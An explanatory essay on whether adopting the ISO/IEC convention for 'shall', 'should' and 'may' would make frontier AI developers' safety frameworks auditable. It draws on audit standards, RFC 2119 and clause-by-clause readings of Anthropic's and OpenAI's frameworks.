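# Would the "shall", "should" and "may" of international standards make voluntary frontier AI safety commitments auditable?

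## Safety frameworks, standards and what an audit compares

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, says how it will assess and limit severe risks from them. The best-known frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their frameworks mix firm promises with plans, hopes and options that the company wants to keep open, often in the same paragraph, so anyone checking whether the company kept its word has to work out which is which. Writers of international standards consistently use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. Frontier developers could do the same. Whether that would make their commitments auditable depends on what an audit is and what an auditor needs besides clear wording.

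### What frontier developers publish

The frontier moves as models improve, so any definition of it has to be relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Its definition of developers includes companies that train such models from scratch and those that significantly extend somebody else's model, for instance by training it further. It excludes companies that only build products on a rented model.

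Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger protections for any model that has it. Developers most often name help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model crosses a threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before it deploys the model. Developers also add rules about who decides, who checks, and how the company may change the framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation nonprofit METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and counted how many contained each of the usual parts.

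| Part | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Capabilities at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Measures against theft of the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and behaviour that make misuse harder | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will stop deploying a model | 9 |
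| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate what a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the company revises the framework | 12 |

These counts show which elements are present, but not how firmly each company has committed itself. For example, METR credits xAI with capability thresholds, but the passage it quotes describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize". The counts also go out of date. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted the change in a later revision of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

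METR proposed such a document in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The AI Seoul Summit turned it into an industry practice. There, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed up to a common set of voluntary commitments. In the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

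The signatories also agreed that each company's framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how safeguards would keep risks below them, and lay down a procedure for a model that crossed one. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories added that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and they promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in judging whether a company adheres to its framework. Outside checking was therefore part of the idea from the beginning, though "if at all" meant that each company was free to have none.

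Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty signatories, and twelve had published a framework by the time of METR's comparison. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from about the same time, lists six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Anyone can check this online, because the companies promised a certain kind of document by a certain date. The promises inside the frameworks are rarely so simple. They are also no longer entirely voluntary, since California and the European Union now attach legal duties to frameworks.

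### ISO, IEC and certification

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft the standards, and any member body interested in a committee's subject has a right to a seat on it. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC, covers electrical and electronic technology. The two organisations share a set of drafting rules, which define how standards use "shall", "should" and "may".

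Neither organisation can make anybody follow a standard. In guidance to its own drafters, ISO (2019) calls its standards "voluntary in nature" and reminds them that legislation always takes precedence. Companies follow the standards largely because other people ask for proof. A buyer who cannot inspect a supplier's factory, for example, can ask for a certificate. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Outside certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies confirm that certifiers are competent, although a certifier may operate without accreditation. In some industries a law or a contract makes certification compulsory.

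Only the decision to claim conformity is voluntary. A manufacturer can ignore ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, but if it wants the certificate, it has to meet requirements it has no say over, and it doesn't decide whether it has met them. A frontier developer writes its own safety framework, can change it, and judges its own performance unless it has agreed to outside review or the law imposes one. Using "shall", "should" and "may" as ISO and IEC do would not by itself supply the committees, certifiers and customers that give those verbs their weight in industry.

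### What an audit compares

ISO's standard for auditing, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating objective evidence to determine how far the audit criteria have been met. Audit criteria are the statements against which the auditor compares the evidence. The result is a finding of either conformity or nonconformity, and nonconformity means that the organisation did not fulfil a requirement.

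Suppose a developer has committed to finishing a certain biological test before it releases any new model. That commitment is the criterion, and the evidence might be a dated test report and the release log. If the report is dated after the release, the auditor records a nonconformity. The auditor does not need to judge whether the test was a good one.

ISO expressly lists an organisation's own policies among the criteria an auditor can audit against, so a safety framework qualifies as it stands. But audit criteria consist of requirements, and much of a typical framework consists of something else. ISO's auditing guide defines a requirement fairly loosely, as an expectation that is stated, obligatory or simply customary. The drafting rules for standards use a much stricter definition, which is the one that matters for the proposal. Under those rules, a requirement is a statement that an organisation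 has to meet, without deviation, before it can claim conformity.

A compliance review examines whether a developer followed its own framework. It does not assess the framework's quality, so a developer could pass by keeping every promise in a weak one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also evaluate its practices against outside standards. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These scores measure what the companies wrote, not whether they followed it.

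Audits also differ in who carries them out, and ISO sorts them into three kinds:

- In a first-party audit an organisation examines itself, or hires someone to do so on its behalf.
- In a second-party audit someone with an interest in the organisation examines it, typically a customer checking a supplier.
- In a third-party audit the examiner is independent, such as a certification body or a government regulator.

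Auditing is patchy among frontier developers. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for internal audit. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to a yearly external audit of its compliance. Anthropic had committed to a third-party review about once a year, limited to procedure rather than outcomes. A bank that buys access to a model could in principle require a second-party audit in the contract.

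Someone outside these arrangements, such as a journalist, can still compare a framework with what the company has made public. This is weaker than an audit because the company chose what to make public. Public material seldom shows the conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it left out or softened a bad result. Brundage and colleagues therefore include access to non-public information in their definition of a frontier AI audit. They do not think companies should publish everything, since some of the detail would help people steal or misuse the models.

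### Binding, kept and enforced

People who call a commitment "auditable" may have any of three things in mind, and a change of vocabulary bears on each of them differently:

1. Can an outsider tell which statements bind the developer?
2. Can an outsider tell whether the developer kept them?
3. Does anything follow if it did not?

A commitment can be clearly binding but hard to audit. Suppose a developer writes, "Before release, the company shall apply appropriate safeguards to any model that reaches the biological threshold." A reader who knows the convention can see that this is binding, because "shall" marks a requirement. Checking it is much harder, because "appropriate" is a discretionary qualifier, a word that lets the developer decide what counts as compliance. If the company fitted one weak filter and judged it appropriate, an auditor would have no criterion for disagreeing. Only a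 release with no safeguards at all would be a clear nonconformity, and the records that would reveal it are inside the company.

Suppose an employee leaks those records and they show exactly that breach. Everybody can agree that the company broke a requirement, yet there may be no consequences. The requirement doesn't mention a regulator, customer or certifier, and the word "shall" gives them no power.

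Better drafting would fix part of this. The company could replace "appropriate safeguards" with a list of measures and a pass mark for each. Adding a consequence for breach would be harder, because someone outside the company usually needs both a reason and the power to act, through a law, a contract or a certificate that the issuer can withdraw. A statement can also be easy to check without binding anyone. If a company says it plans to publish its test results by 1 March, anyone can check on 2 March whether it did, but the company can drop the plan without breaching anything because it only stated an intention.

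### The case for the vocabulary and the case against it

The argument in favour starts from the vagueness of existing frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that a reader often cannot determine whether a company has kept its commitments. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" cluster around the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. The researchers also found that companies had loosened the text between versions. xAI used "would" for its commitments in February 2025 and "may" throughout in August, with no published explanation. If the verbs had fixed meanings, a change like that would clearly withdraw a requirement. Auditors already know the convention, and Brundage and colleagues consider it critical to have a meaningful set of standards to audit against. Developers could still keep as many options open as they want by writing "may", and readers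 would know not to rely on those options.

However, it may be a mistake to write a framework like a standard. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that frameworks can serve internal learning as well as external accountability, and that loose, revisable language may suit a field in which nobody yet knows which practices work. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" for much the same reason. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026, whereas ISO took eight years to replace the previous edition of its auditing guide. Rigid wording in a document that changes this often could hold a company to a test that is no longer informative. It could also backfire, because developers have a motive to write fewer "shall" statements if each one is a potential nonconformity. Brundage and colleagues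 worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and clear verbs make that kind of auditing easier. Frameworks also lack more than clear wording. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute credits five leading developers with fuller frameworks than before but judges that the frameworks "have weak teeth", citing gaps in quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

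## How ISO and IEC documents mark requirements, recommendations and permissions

The rules for "shall", "should" and "may" are in Clause 7 of Part 2 of the *ISO/IEC Directives*, the joint rulebook for the committees that write ISO and IEC standards. Part 1 covers procedure, such as how members vote on a draft, and Part 2 covers how the standards are written.

### The edition in force

ISO and IEC published the ninth edition of Part 2 in May 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021). It was still current in mid-2026, judging by slides from Japan's standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026), which quote a clause citing "Part 2:2021" from the new Part 1, due out on 1 July 2026. ISO and IEC may have revised Part 2 since then. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told ISO's committees that Part 2 now holds the rules for drafting management system standards, which implies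 some change to its text. But none of the twenty changes he describes concerns the verbs, so the 2021 clauses are still the ones to use.

No committee can change these rules alone. Under the new Part 1 from ISO/IEC (2026), a joint team maintains the Directives, and the technical management boards of both organisations approve every change. A committee that finds "shall" too strong can write "should" instead, but it can't give "shall" a softer meaning. A frontier developer that borrowed the verbs could redefine them in the next version of its commitments, unless it committed to using the ISO and IEC definitions.

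### Requirements, recommendations and permissions

Part 2 defines each class of statement. A requirement (clause 3.3.3) has to be met without deviation before anyone can claim conformity, and its criteria have to be objectively verifiable. A recommendation (3.3.4) conveys a choice or course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable, without necessarily mentioning or excluding others. A permission (3.3.5) conveys consent or liberty to do something. Clause 7 assigns verbs to these three classes and to two others.

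| Class | Clause | Verb | Negative form | Some accepted equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 7.2 | shall | shall not | is to; is required to; has to; only … is permitted |
| Recommendation | 7.3 | should | should not | it is recommended that; ought to |
| Permission | 7.4 | may | none | is permitted; is allowed |
| Possibility and capability | 7.5 | can | cannot | be able to; it is possible to |
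| External constraint | 7.6 | must | none | none |

Drafters use the equivalent phrases where the preferred verb won't fit grammatically. One of them, "only … is permitted", can mislead readers because it contains a word of permission but expresses a requirement. If only trained staff are permitted to open a cabinet, letting a visitor open it is a nonconformity. In procedures and test methods, drafters also write requirements as commands, such as "Switch on the recorder".

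An organisation can ignore a recommendation without having a reason and still claim conformity. ISO/IEC (2004), an earlier edition, explains more fully that "should" can mean a course of action is "preferred but not necessarily required", while "should not" means "deprecated but not prohibited". An auditor could mention a departure from a recommendation but could not record it as a nonconformity. However, a court might treat the same published advice as the conduct it expects of a careful company.

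A permission matters mainly where another provision would otherwise forbid the action. In one example from ISO/IEC, a manufacturer may use one connector standard as an alternative to another if the hardware has already qualified under a third. An auditor who finds the alternative in use has to check for that earlier qualification. Where no provision forbids the action, "may" adds little. A developer is already free to pause training, so writing that it may do so adds no duty or freedom.

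### "Can" and "must"

"Can" expresses a possibility or a capability, which Part 2 defines separately (3.3.6 and 3.3.7). Both are matters of fact, for example that a connector can fail in corrosive air or that engineers can use certain measurements to compare set-ups of the same sprayer. In everyday English, "may" expresses possibility as well as permission. A company might warn that a model "may help an attacker" and also say that it "may restrict access". Under clause 7.5, the warning would need "can", so readers would no longer have to work out from context which sentence describes a possibility and which reserves the company's freedom to act.

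"Must" marks an external constraint, which is a constraint or obligation on the user that comes from outside the document. ISO/IEC gives two examples in clause 7.6. Buildings in Japan must be earthquake-resistant because the country is seismically active, and fish must keep a balance of salt and water in their bodies to stay healthy. Drafters include such facts to inform the reader, not as requirements of the document.

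Clause 7.2 therefore prohibits using "must" in place of "shall". Otherwise, readers could not tell whether a duty came from the standard or from somewhere else. An organisation that misses a requirement of the standard loses its claim to conformity, and the committee can amend the requirement if it proves unreasonable. If the organisation breaks a building law, it answers to the authorities, and no standards committee can excuse it.

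The bar on "must" goes against ordinary usage. Many English speakers consider "must" the strongest of these verbs, and the US government's plain-language guidelines recommend it for obligations. In a developer's framework, "high-risk models must pass an internal review" would sound like a firm promise. Under the ISO and IEC convention, it would mean that a law or other outside constraint requires the review. The distinction could still be useful to frontier developers now that California and the European Union attach legal duties to their frameworks. Developers could write "must" for what a statute requires and "shall" for their own voluntary additions, so that readers could see how much of the framework would remain if the law were repealed.

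### The rules behind the verbs

The verb only marks a statement as a requirement, recommendation or permission. Several other rules in Part 2 determine whether anyone can use the statement.

Under clause 7.1, the user of a document shall be able to identify the requirements to satisfy in order to claim conformance, and to tell them apart from everything else. The 2018 edition used "needs to" instead of "shall". The editors changed this in 2021, bringing the rule into line with its own vocabulary. They also added that drafters shall not use any verb outside the tables to express a provision. Stanton and Menzies (2021), presenting the new edition on behalf of ISO and IEC, described this limit as a clarification.

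Clause 5.5, on verifiability, has the most bearing on audits. Drafters shall include only requirements that can be objectively verified. They are to avoid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength", because these depend on the reader's judgement. A committee also has to leave out any requirement on a product's stability, reliability or lifetime if no known test can verify it in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute for such a test. The rule protects the meaning of "shall" by keeping some desirable requirements out of standards. Leaving out such requirements would be harder for a frontier developer to accept, because some of its most important commitments concern risks that nobody can yet measure well.

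Under clause 5.4 of Part 2, drafters are to express requirements in terms of performance rather than design wherever possible. In Part 2's example, a design requirement would be that a table shall have four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would give the strength and stability that the table shall show under test. Performance requirements leave room for new technology, but they need a test that everybody accepts. A committee that cannot agree on a test has a reason to fall back on design requirements, which are easier to check.

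Under clause 9.4, drafters also state tolerances unambiguously, writing "from 63 % to 67 %" for a range, and make any value given only for information clearly distinguishable from the requirements. If a framework mentioned a score of 60% on some test, its writers would have to show under this last rule whether 60% was a limit or an illustration.

A requirement often refers to another document, and anyone claiming conformity then has to meet the relevant part of that document too. Normative references are the documents a user needs in order to apply a standard. Clause 10.2 limits them to publicly available documents, whether free or on sale to anyone on fair terms. Under Clause 10.4, a reference without a date includes all later amendments and revisions. Suppose a framework contained the sentence "Staff shall handle model weights in accordance with the company's security policy." If that policy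 is internal, an outside reader cannot see what is required, even though the sentence uses "shall", and a standard could not list the policy as a normative reference. Because the reference has no date, the company can also change the requirement without changing the framework.

Drafters also keep requirements out of introductions and explanatory notes, so that nobody has to search the background material for them. ISO and IEC apply the same principle to a whole type of publication, the Technical Report, which contains data or information. According to Stanton and Menzies, the 2021 edition bars requirements, recommendations and permissions from these reports. A frontier developer following the same rule would put every commitment in its framework and none in the accompanying blog post.

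Under the neutrality principle in Part 2, drafters also write requirements so that the supplier, a customer or an independent body could each assess conformity. Drafters who choose the right verbs and intend to follow this principle can still fall short of it. In February 2026, ISO and IEC published the second edition of ISO/IEC 17007, which gives separate guidance for people drafting documents that others will use to assess conformity (ISO/IEC, 2026).

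Another of Part 2's general principles is that a document does not in itself oblige anyone to follow it, so "shall" in a standard means roughly "do this if you want to claim conformity". A company makes that claim separately, for instance by putting an ISO 9001 certificate on its website, and a safety framework has no obvious counterpart. A developer borrowing the verbs would need to state plainly that it claims conformity with the framework, from what date and for which models. Otherwise it could argue that its "shall" statements were conditions for a claim it had never made.

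### Where the system strains

Until 2021, ISO and IEC's table of permissions listed "may not" as the negative of "may", with the meaning "it is not required that". In a standard, "The operator may not test the alarm" therefore allowed the operator to skip the test, though ordinary readers would take it as a ban. In the 2021 edition of their drafting rules, ISO and IEC deleted the entry, called negative permissions ambiguous, and told drafters to state what is permitted or to write a requirement or recommendation not to do something. Clause 7.2 also tells drafters not to use "may not" for a prohibition.

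Older standards can still contain "may not" in its old sense, because the new rules applied to enquiry drafts and to final drafts registered after October 2021. The phrase would be more ambiguous in a safety framework, where it could have a third meaning. "The company may not release a model above this threshold" could be a prohibition, permission to hold the model back, or a forecast that the release might not happen.

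Companies routinely use "will" when they make promises, but it has no entry in any of the five tables, so under clause 7.1 a drafter cannot use it to express a provision. The omission does little harm in standards because their writers are telling other people what to do, as in "the laboratory shall calibrate its instruments". People describing their own future conduct usually write "we will".

ISO and IEC also switch from "shall" to "will" in their own rules. Under clause 1.5.5 of ISO/IEC's new Part 1, if staff ask for changes to a proposal for a new technical committee, the proposer "shall" make them or justify not making them. If the proposer refuses and asks for a vote anyway, "the technical management board will decide on appropriate action". The clause uses "shall" for the duties of the proposer and of the staff who check the proposal, but "will" for the board. Part 1 is a procedural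 rulebook and not a standard, so the limits in Part 2 arguably do not apply to it. The tables in Part 2 also do not settle whether the board has a duty to decide.

The present tense raises the same difficulty. Standards use it for information, which Part 2 treats as a "statement" (3.3.2), separate from requirements and recommendations. A developer that writes "We test every model before release" probably wants readers to rely on the sentence. In a standard, the same sentence would describe current practice without committing the developer to continue it. To convert its framework to the ISO and IEC verbs, a developer would have to decide whether each "we will" and "we test" was a requirement, a recommendation or only a statement of intent, for which ISO and IEC have no class.

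Part 2 also contains qualifiers that make requirements hard to check. Under clause 8.6, "Whenever possible, inclusive terminology shall be used", and committees shall update older documents "as feasible". An auditor who found an outdated term in a ten-year-old standard could not show a breach without first showing that an update had been feasible. The qualifiers are reasonable in a rule about thousands of existing documents. But they were hard to avoid even in the document that contains clause 5.5, and they will be harder to avoid for a frontier developer writing about technology that does not yet exist.

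### Two other conventions

Internet engineers define these words differently. In RFC 2119, which Scott Bradner wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force in 1997, "must" and "shall" both mark an absolute requirement. "Should" is stronger than in an ISO or IEC document. Engineers can ignore an item marked "should" if they have a valid reason in particular circumstances, but only after understanding the full implications and weighing them carefully. "May" marks something optional. Bradner also told authors to use the words sparingly, where they are needed for systems to work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm.

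An auditor could do more with Bradner's "should" in RFC 2119 than with the ISO and IEC version. If a company departed from a recommendation, the auditor could ask who considered the departure and when. If nobody had, the company would have failed to follow the convention. However, RFC 2119 does not require the company to record its reasoning. A "comply or explain" rule would go further, requiring the company to follow the recommendation or publish its reason for departing from it.

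Engineers later argued about whether a lower-case "should" carried the special meaning, until Barry Leiba settled the matter in 2017 with RFC 8174, which says the words have their defined meanings only in capitals and are otherwise ordinary English. This would help a developer writing for the public, who could capitalise the key words in the few statements it meant to be held to and write the rest normally. But RFC 8174 also confirms that text can be binding without the capitalised words, so a reader could not treat every sentence that lacks them as optional.

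US military specifications give "will" a defined role. Under MIL-STD-490A, a 1985 standard on writing specifications that MIL-STD-961 later replaced, "shall" marks binding provisions, while "should" and "may" mark non-mandatory ones. "Will" can declare the contracting agency's purpose or refer to the future. The standard's example is "Power for the motor will be supplied by the ship." The contractor building the motor needs to know this but does not have to supply the power.

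| Word | ISO and IEC | RFC 2119, in capitals | MIL-STD-490A |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | Absolute requirement | Binding |
| must | Constraint from outside the document | Absolute requirement | No set meaning |
| should | Preferred course; departing needs no reason | Follow unless there is a weighed reason not to | Not mandatory |
| may | Permission | Truly optional | Not mandatory |
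| will | No place in the tables | No set meaning | Purpose of the agency, or plain future |

The military usage depends on having two parties. An agency writes the specification and a contractor carries it out, so the choice between "shall" and "will" shows which of them is responsible for each task. With a safety framework, the same company does both. If its "we will" statements were read the military way, they would be declarations of purpose and the company would have bound itself to very little, whereas in ordinary English "we will" is a promise. Both readings are valid, so a framework that uses "will" needs to define it.

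### One clause in five forms

Suppose a developer's release log and correspondence prove that it released a model on 1 June although no outside laboratory had repeated the model's biological test. An auditor's conclusion would depend on the wording of one clause in the developer's framework.

1. **"Before release, the developer shall have an outside laboratory repeat the biological test."** This is a nonconformity. The auditor can cite the clause and the release log, and the developer's reasons for skipping the test do not change the finding.
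2. **"Before release, the developer should have an outside laboratory repeat the biological test."** The developer departed from a recommendation, which is not a nonconformity. The auditor can report the departure and ask about it, but the developer does not owe an explanation.
3. **"Before release, the developer may have an outside laboratory repeat the biological test."** The developer chose not to use a permission, so there is nothing to report. The clause would have mattered if the developer had sent the test out and another clause required it to keep all test materials in-house.
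4. **"Before release, the developer can have an outside laboratory repeat the biological test."** This is a claim about what is possible. The auditor could check whether any laboratory was able to do the work. If none was, the framework contains a factual error, but the release still did not breach it.
5. **"Before release, the developer must have an outside laboratory repeat the biological test."** The clause reports a duty that comes from elsewhere, so the auditor cannot record a nonconformity against the framework. If a law does demand the repeat test, the release may have been illegal, and that is a matter for the regulator. If there is no such law, the developer either misread its legal position or used "must" in the everyday sense, and the auditor cannot tell which from the clause alone.

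## Sorting the statements in current safety frameworks

Few real clauses are as clear as those five versions of one sentence. Frontier developers write mostly in "we will", "we expect" and the plain present tense, and ISO and IEC assign none of these to requirements, recommendations or permissions. A reviewer therefore has to decide how binding each statement is, using steps that another reader could repeat.

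### A sorting procedure

1. Split the text into single statements, each with one actor and one act.
2. Find the actor and the verb. The actor could be the company, one of its officers, the whole industry or nobody at all.
3. Note any conditions and discretionary qualifiers, and who decides whether a condition holds.
4. Assign a force: requirement, recommendation, permission or statement of intent.
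5. Flag any statement that fits none of these, or more than one, and write down why.

A rule about internal complaints in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows why a reviewer should split sentences into separate statements before classifying them. When an employee reports a possible breach of the policy, Anthropic "will promptly investigate", take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report proves correct, and document the report and its findings. The rule is one sentence with one "will", but it contains three statements. "Promptly" leaves Anthropic some discretion over the first, and "appropriate and proportional" leaves it a great deal over the second. A missing file would clearly breach the third. A reviewer who classified the sentence as a whole would probably call it a vague requirement and overlook the duty to document, which is easy to check.

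The fourth step needs a rule for "will", since ISO and IEC don't supply one. The ordinary reading seems fairest. A company that writes "we will" about its own conduct has made a promise, so the statement counts as a requirement unless the company labels it as something weaker. "We expect", "we aim" and "we intend" mark statements of intent. A sentence in the present tense, such as "we test every model", usually needs a flag. Reviewers who prefer other rules should settle them before they start reading, or their trust in a company may affect whether they treat its "will" as a promise or a hope.

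A label can appear far from the statements it governs. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic published its plans for stronger safeguards in sentences such as "Our deployment safeguards will employ a defense-in-depth strategy". In the introduction to those plans, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) calls them "non-binding descriptions", so every "will" below it marks a statement of intent. Clauses that release a company from a promise can be just as far from that promise, so a reviewer needs to read the whole document again to look for both labels and release clauses.

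### Phrases of different force

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as the latest version of its policy. That version had taken effect on 8 July. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI was still classifying models under it on 1 September 2026 (*Path to Astra*). By then OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

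| Company | Phrase | Force | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Requirement | Little; anyone can check the dates |
| Anthropic | "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" | Recommendation | The actor is any frontier developer, Anthropic included |
| Anthropic | "we may provide public notice" | Permission | It applies to confirmed breaches with a material safety risk |
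| Anthropic | "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" | Statement of intent | Anthropic adds that it cannot guarantee this |
| OpenAI | "are required to have robust and effective safeguards" | Requirement | "Robust" and "effective" are discretionary qualifiers |
| OpenAI | "we may decide to monitor it as a Tracked Category" | Permission | Other promises depend on this decision |
| OpenAI | "the kinds of safeguards we expect to need" | Statement of intent | The list can change as the expectation does |
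| OpenAI | "halt further development" | Flagged | A command in a column of "guidelines" |

Under its framework, xAI "may utilize" the capability thresholds that METR quoted. This statement is a permission, so xAI could ignore the thresholds without breaching it.

### Anthropic's two columns

In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that one developer cannot control the total risk alone. This is the closest thing to a trial of a fixed vocabulary, and the separation has remained through four revisions.

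It is a table with four rows, each for a capability that would call for stronger protection. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access to carry out sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research. The middle column is headed "our plan as a company", and the right-hand column contains "ambitious industry-wide recommendations".

The right-hand column is close to what ISO and IEC would want. Every row begins with "A frontier developer should", and Anthropic states elsewhere that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so readers are unlikely to mistake the recommendations for promises. For novel weapons, for example, Anthropic suggests that developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a demanding level on the research organisation RAND's scale. If Anthropic fell short of that level, it would be departing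 from its own advice but not breaching its policy.

Unlike ISO and IEC, Anthropic also attaches a reporting duty to these recommendations. In its Risk Reports, which are regular public accounts of the dangers its models pose, it has to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and, "as relevant", whether it believes it meets the corresponding standard. It also has to keep its practice in line with the protections it describes in those reports or report any noteworthy departure. Both rules resemble "comply or explain", though Anthropic judges what is relevant or noteworthy.

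The company column is harder to sort. Anthropic calls its contents a "plan" in the heading and "commitments" in a footnote, which adds that the column is an overview and contains nothing additional. Three of the four rows mix "we will" with "we expect". In the row on known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says that it will maintain or improve its current protections, but also that "specifics may change", that it will keep its measures at least as robust, and that it expects to meet the industry-wide standard. "Specifics may change" could be a forecast or a permission. Under ISO and IEC rules, Anthropic would have to use "can" for a forecast and "may" for a permission.

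Because the column is a summary, how binding each item is depends on its source. Some items come from the body of the policy, where "we will" is a promise. Others come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic does not mark which items come from which source. In the row on automated research, a single "We will" introduces five items. One, publishing Risk Reports subject to outside review, comes from the policy itself. Another is to make Anthropic's internal testers better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this as a former Roadmap goal, so Anthropic could have missed it without breaching the policy.

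The policy also requires outside review in fewer cases than the table does. In the table, Risk Reports at this threshold are subject to review by at least one outside party. Section 3.6 of the policy requires this review only if the report is also "significantly redacted", or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests it. Since the footnote rules out additional commitments, an auditor would have to apply section 3.6.

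Section 3.6 also shows why searching for the standard verbs is not enough. One of the policy's rare uses of "shall" is in the sentence explaining when a report "shall be deemed significantly redacted", where the verb helps define a term rather than imposing a requirement. Later in the section, Anthropic writes that a reviewing organisation "may not have a financial interest in Anthropic", which is clearly a prohibition, despite the ambiguous "may not". A search that treated every "shall" as a requirement and every "may" as a permission would misclassify both statements.

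Anthropic calls the Roadmap itself a "requirement", so failing to maintain one would breach the policy, but missing every goal in it would not. Some of the goals are still easier to check than the promises. The jailbreak goal had a target date of 1 January 2027 and a stated test, a report comparing Anthropic's internal findings with those from its bug bounties. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic set the test and graded the result, so its announcement is weak evidence by itself, but an auditor would know which report to ask for.

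The governance section is the easiest to sort. Anthropic introduces it with "We commit to the following governance measures", and most of the statements that follow use "we will". Readers can therefore treat the listed measures as commitments, apart from the occasional "may". A developer could make much of its framework clearer by adding similar introductory sentences, without rewriting the whole framework in standards language.

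Clear labels can also reveal that a company has promised less than before. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the AI governance think tank GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. The researchers welcomed the extra transparency but noted that it still depended largely on self-reporting. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

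### OpenAI's main promise

OpenAI's main promise is to hold back a dangerous model until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI phrases this in three ways in the first four pages of its framework: "we won't deploy", "we do not deploy" and "are required to have". On a strict ISO and IEC reading, only the last would be a requirement, because "is required to" is an accepted equivalent of "shall". OpenAI surely did not intend that distinction, and a reviewer should class all three as requirements. But if OpenAI adopted the ISO and IEC definitions without rewriting these sentences, it would accidentally weaken two of them.

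The promise also depends on a discretionary qualifier, because the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. ISO and IEC tell their drafters to avoid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version had stronger requirements for what it means to minimise risks sufficiently, and the framework has a section on the subject. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. An auditor could check that each of them did so, but it would be harder to show that they had accepted inadequate safeguards.

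OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. For a Critical capability, the instruction in the framework's main table is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A command like this would normally be a requirement, but the column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and guidelines are usually recommendations. Because the verb and the heading conflict, the statement needs to be flagged.

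This ambiguity became important in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. To end the halt, OpenAI only has to specify the standard. A separate statement in the framework requires the safeguards themselves during development. To check whether OpenAI followed the halt clause, an auditor would need to know when it decided that Astra was Critical, when it specified the standard, and whether it continued development in between. OpenAI decides when a model has reached the level, so it could postpone the halt by deciding slowly.

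OpenAI's promise to hold back a model applies only to Tracked Categories, the areas for which it sets High and Critical thresholds. Earlier in the framework, OpenAI says it "may decide" to track a capability that it finds presents a real risk of severe harm. It then lists five criteria and says it treats a capability as tracked if the risk meets them. A reviewer would need to know which sentence takes precedence, because the first makes tracking optional while the second makes it sound automatic.

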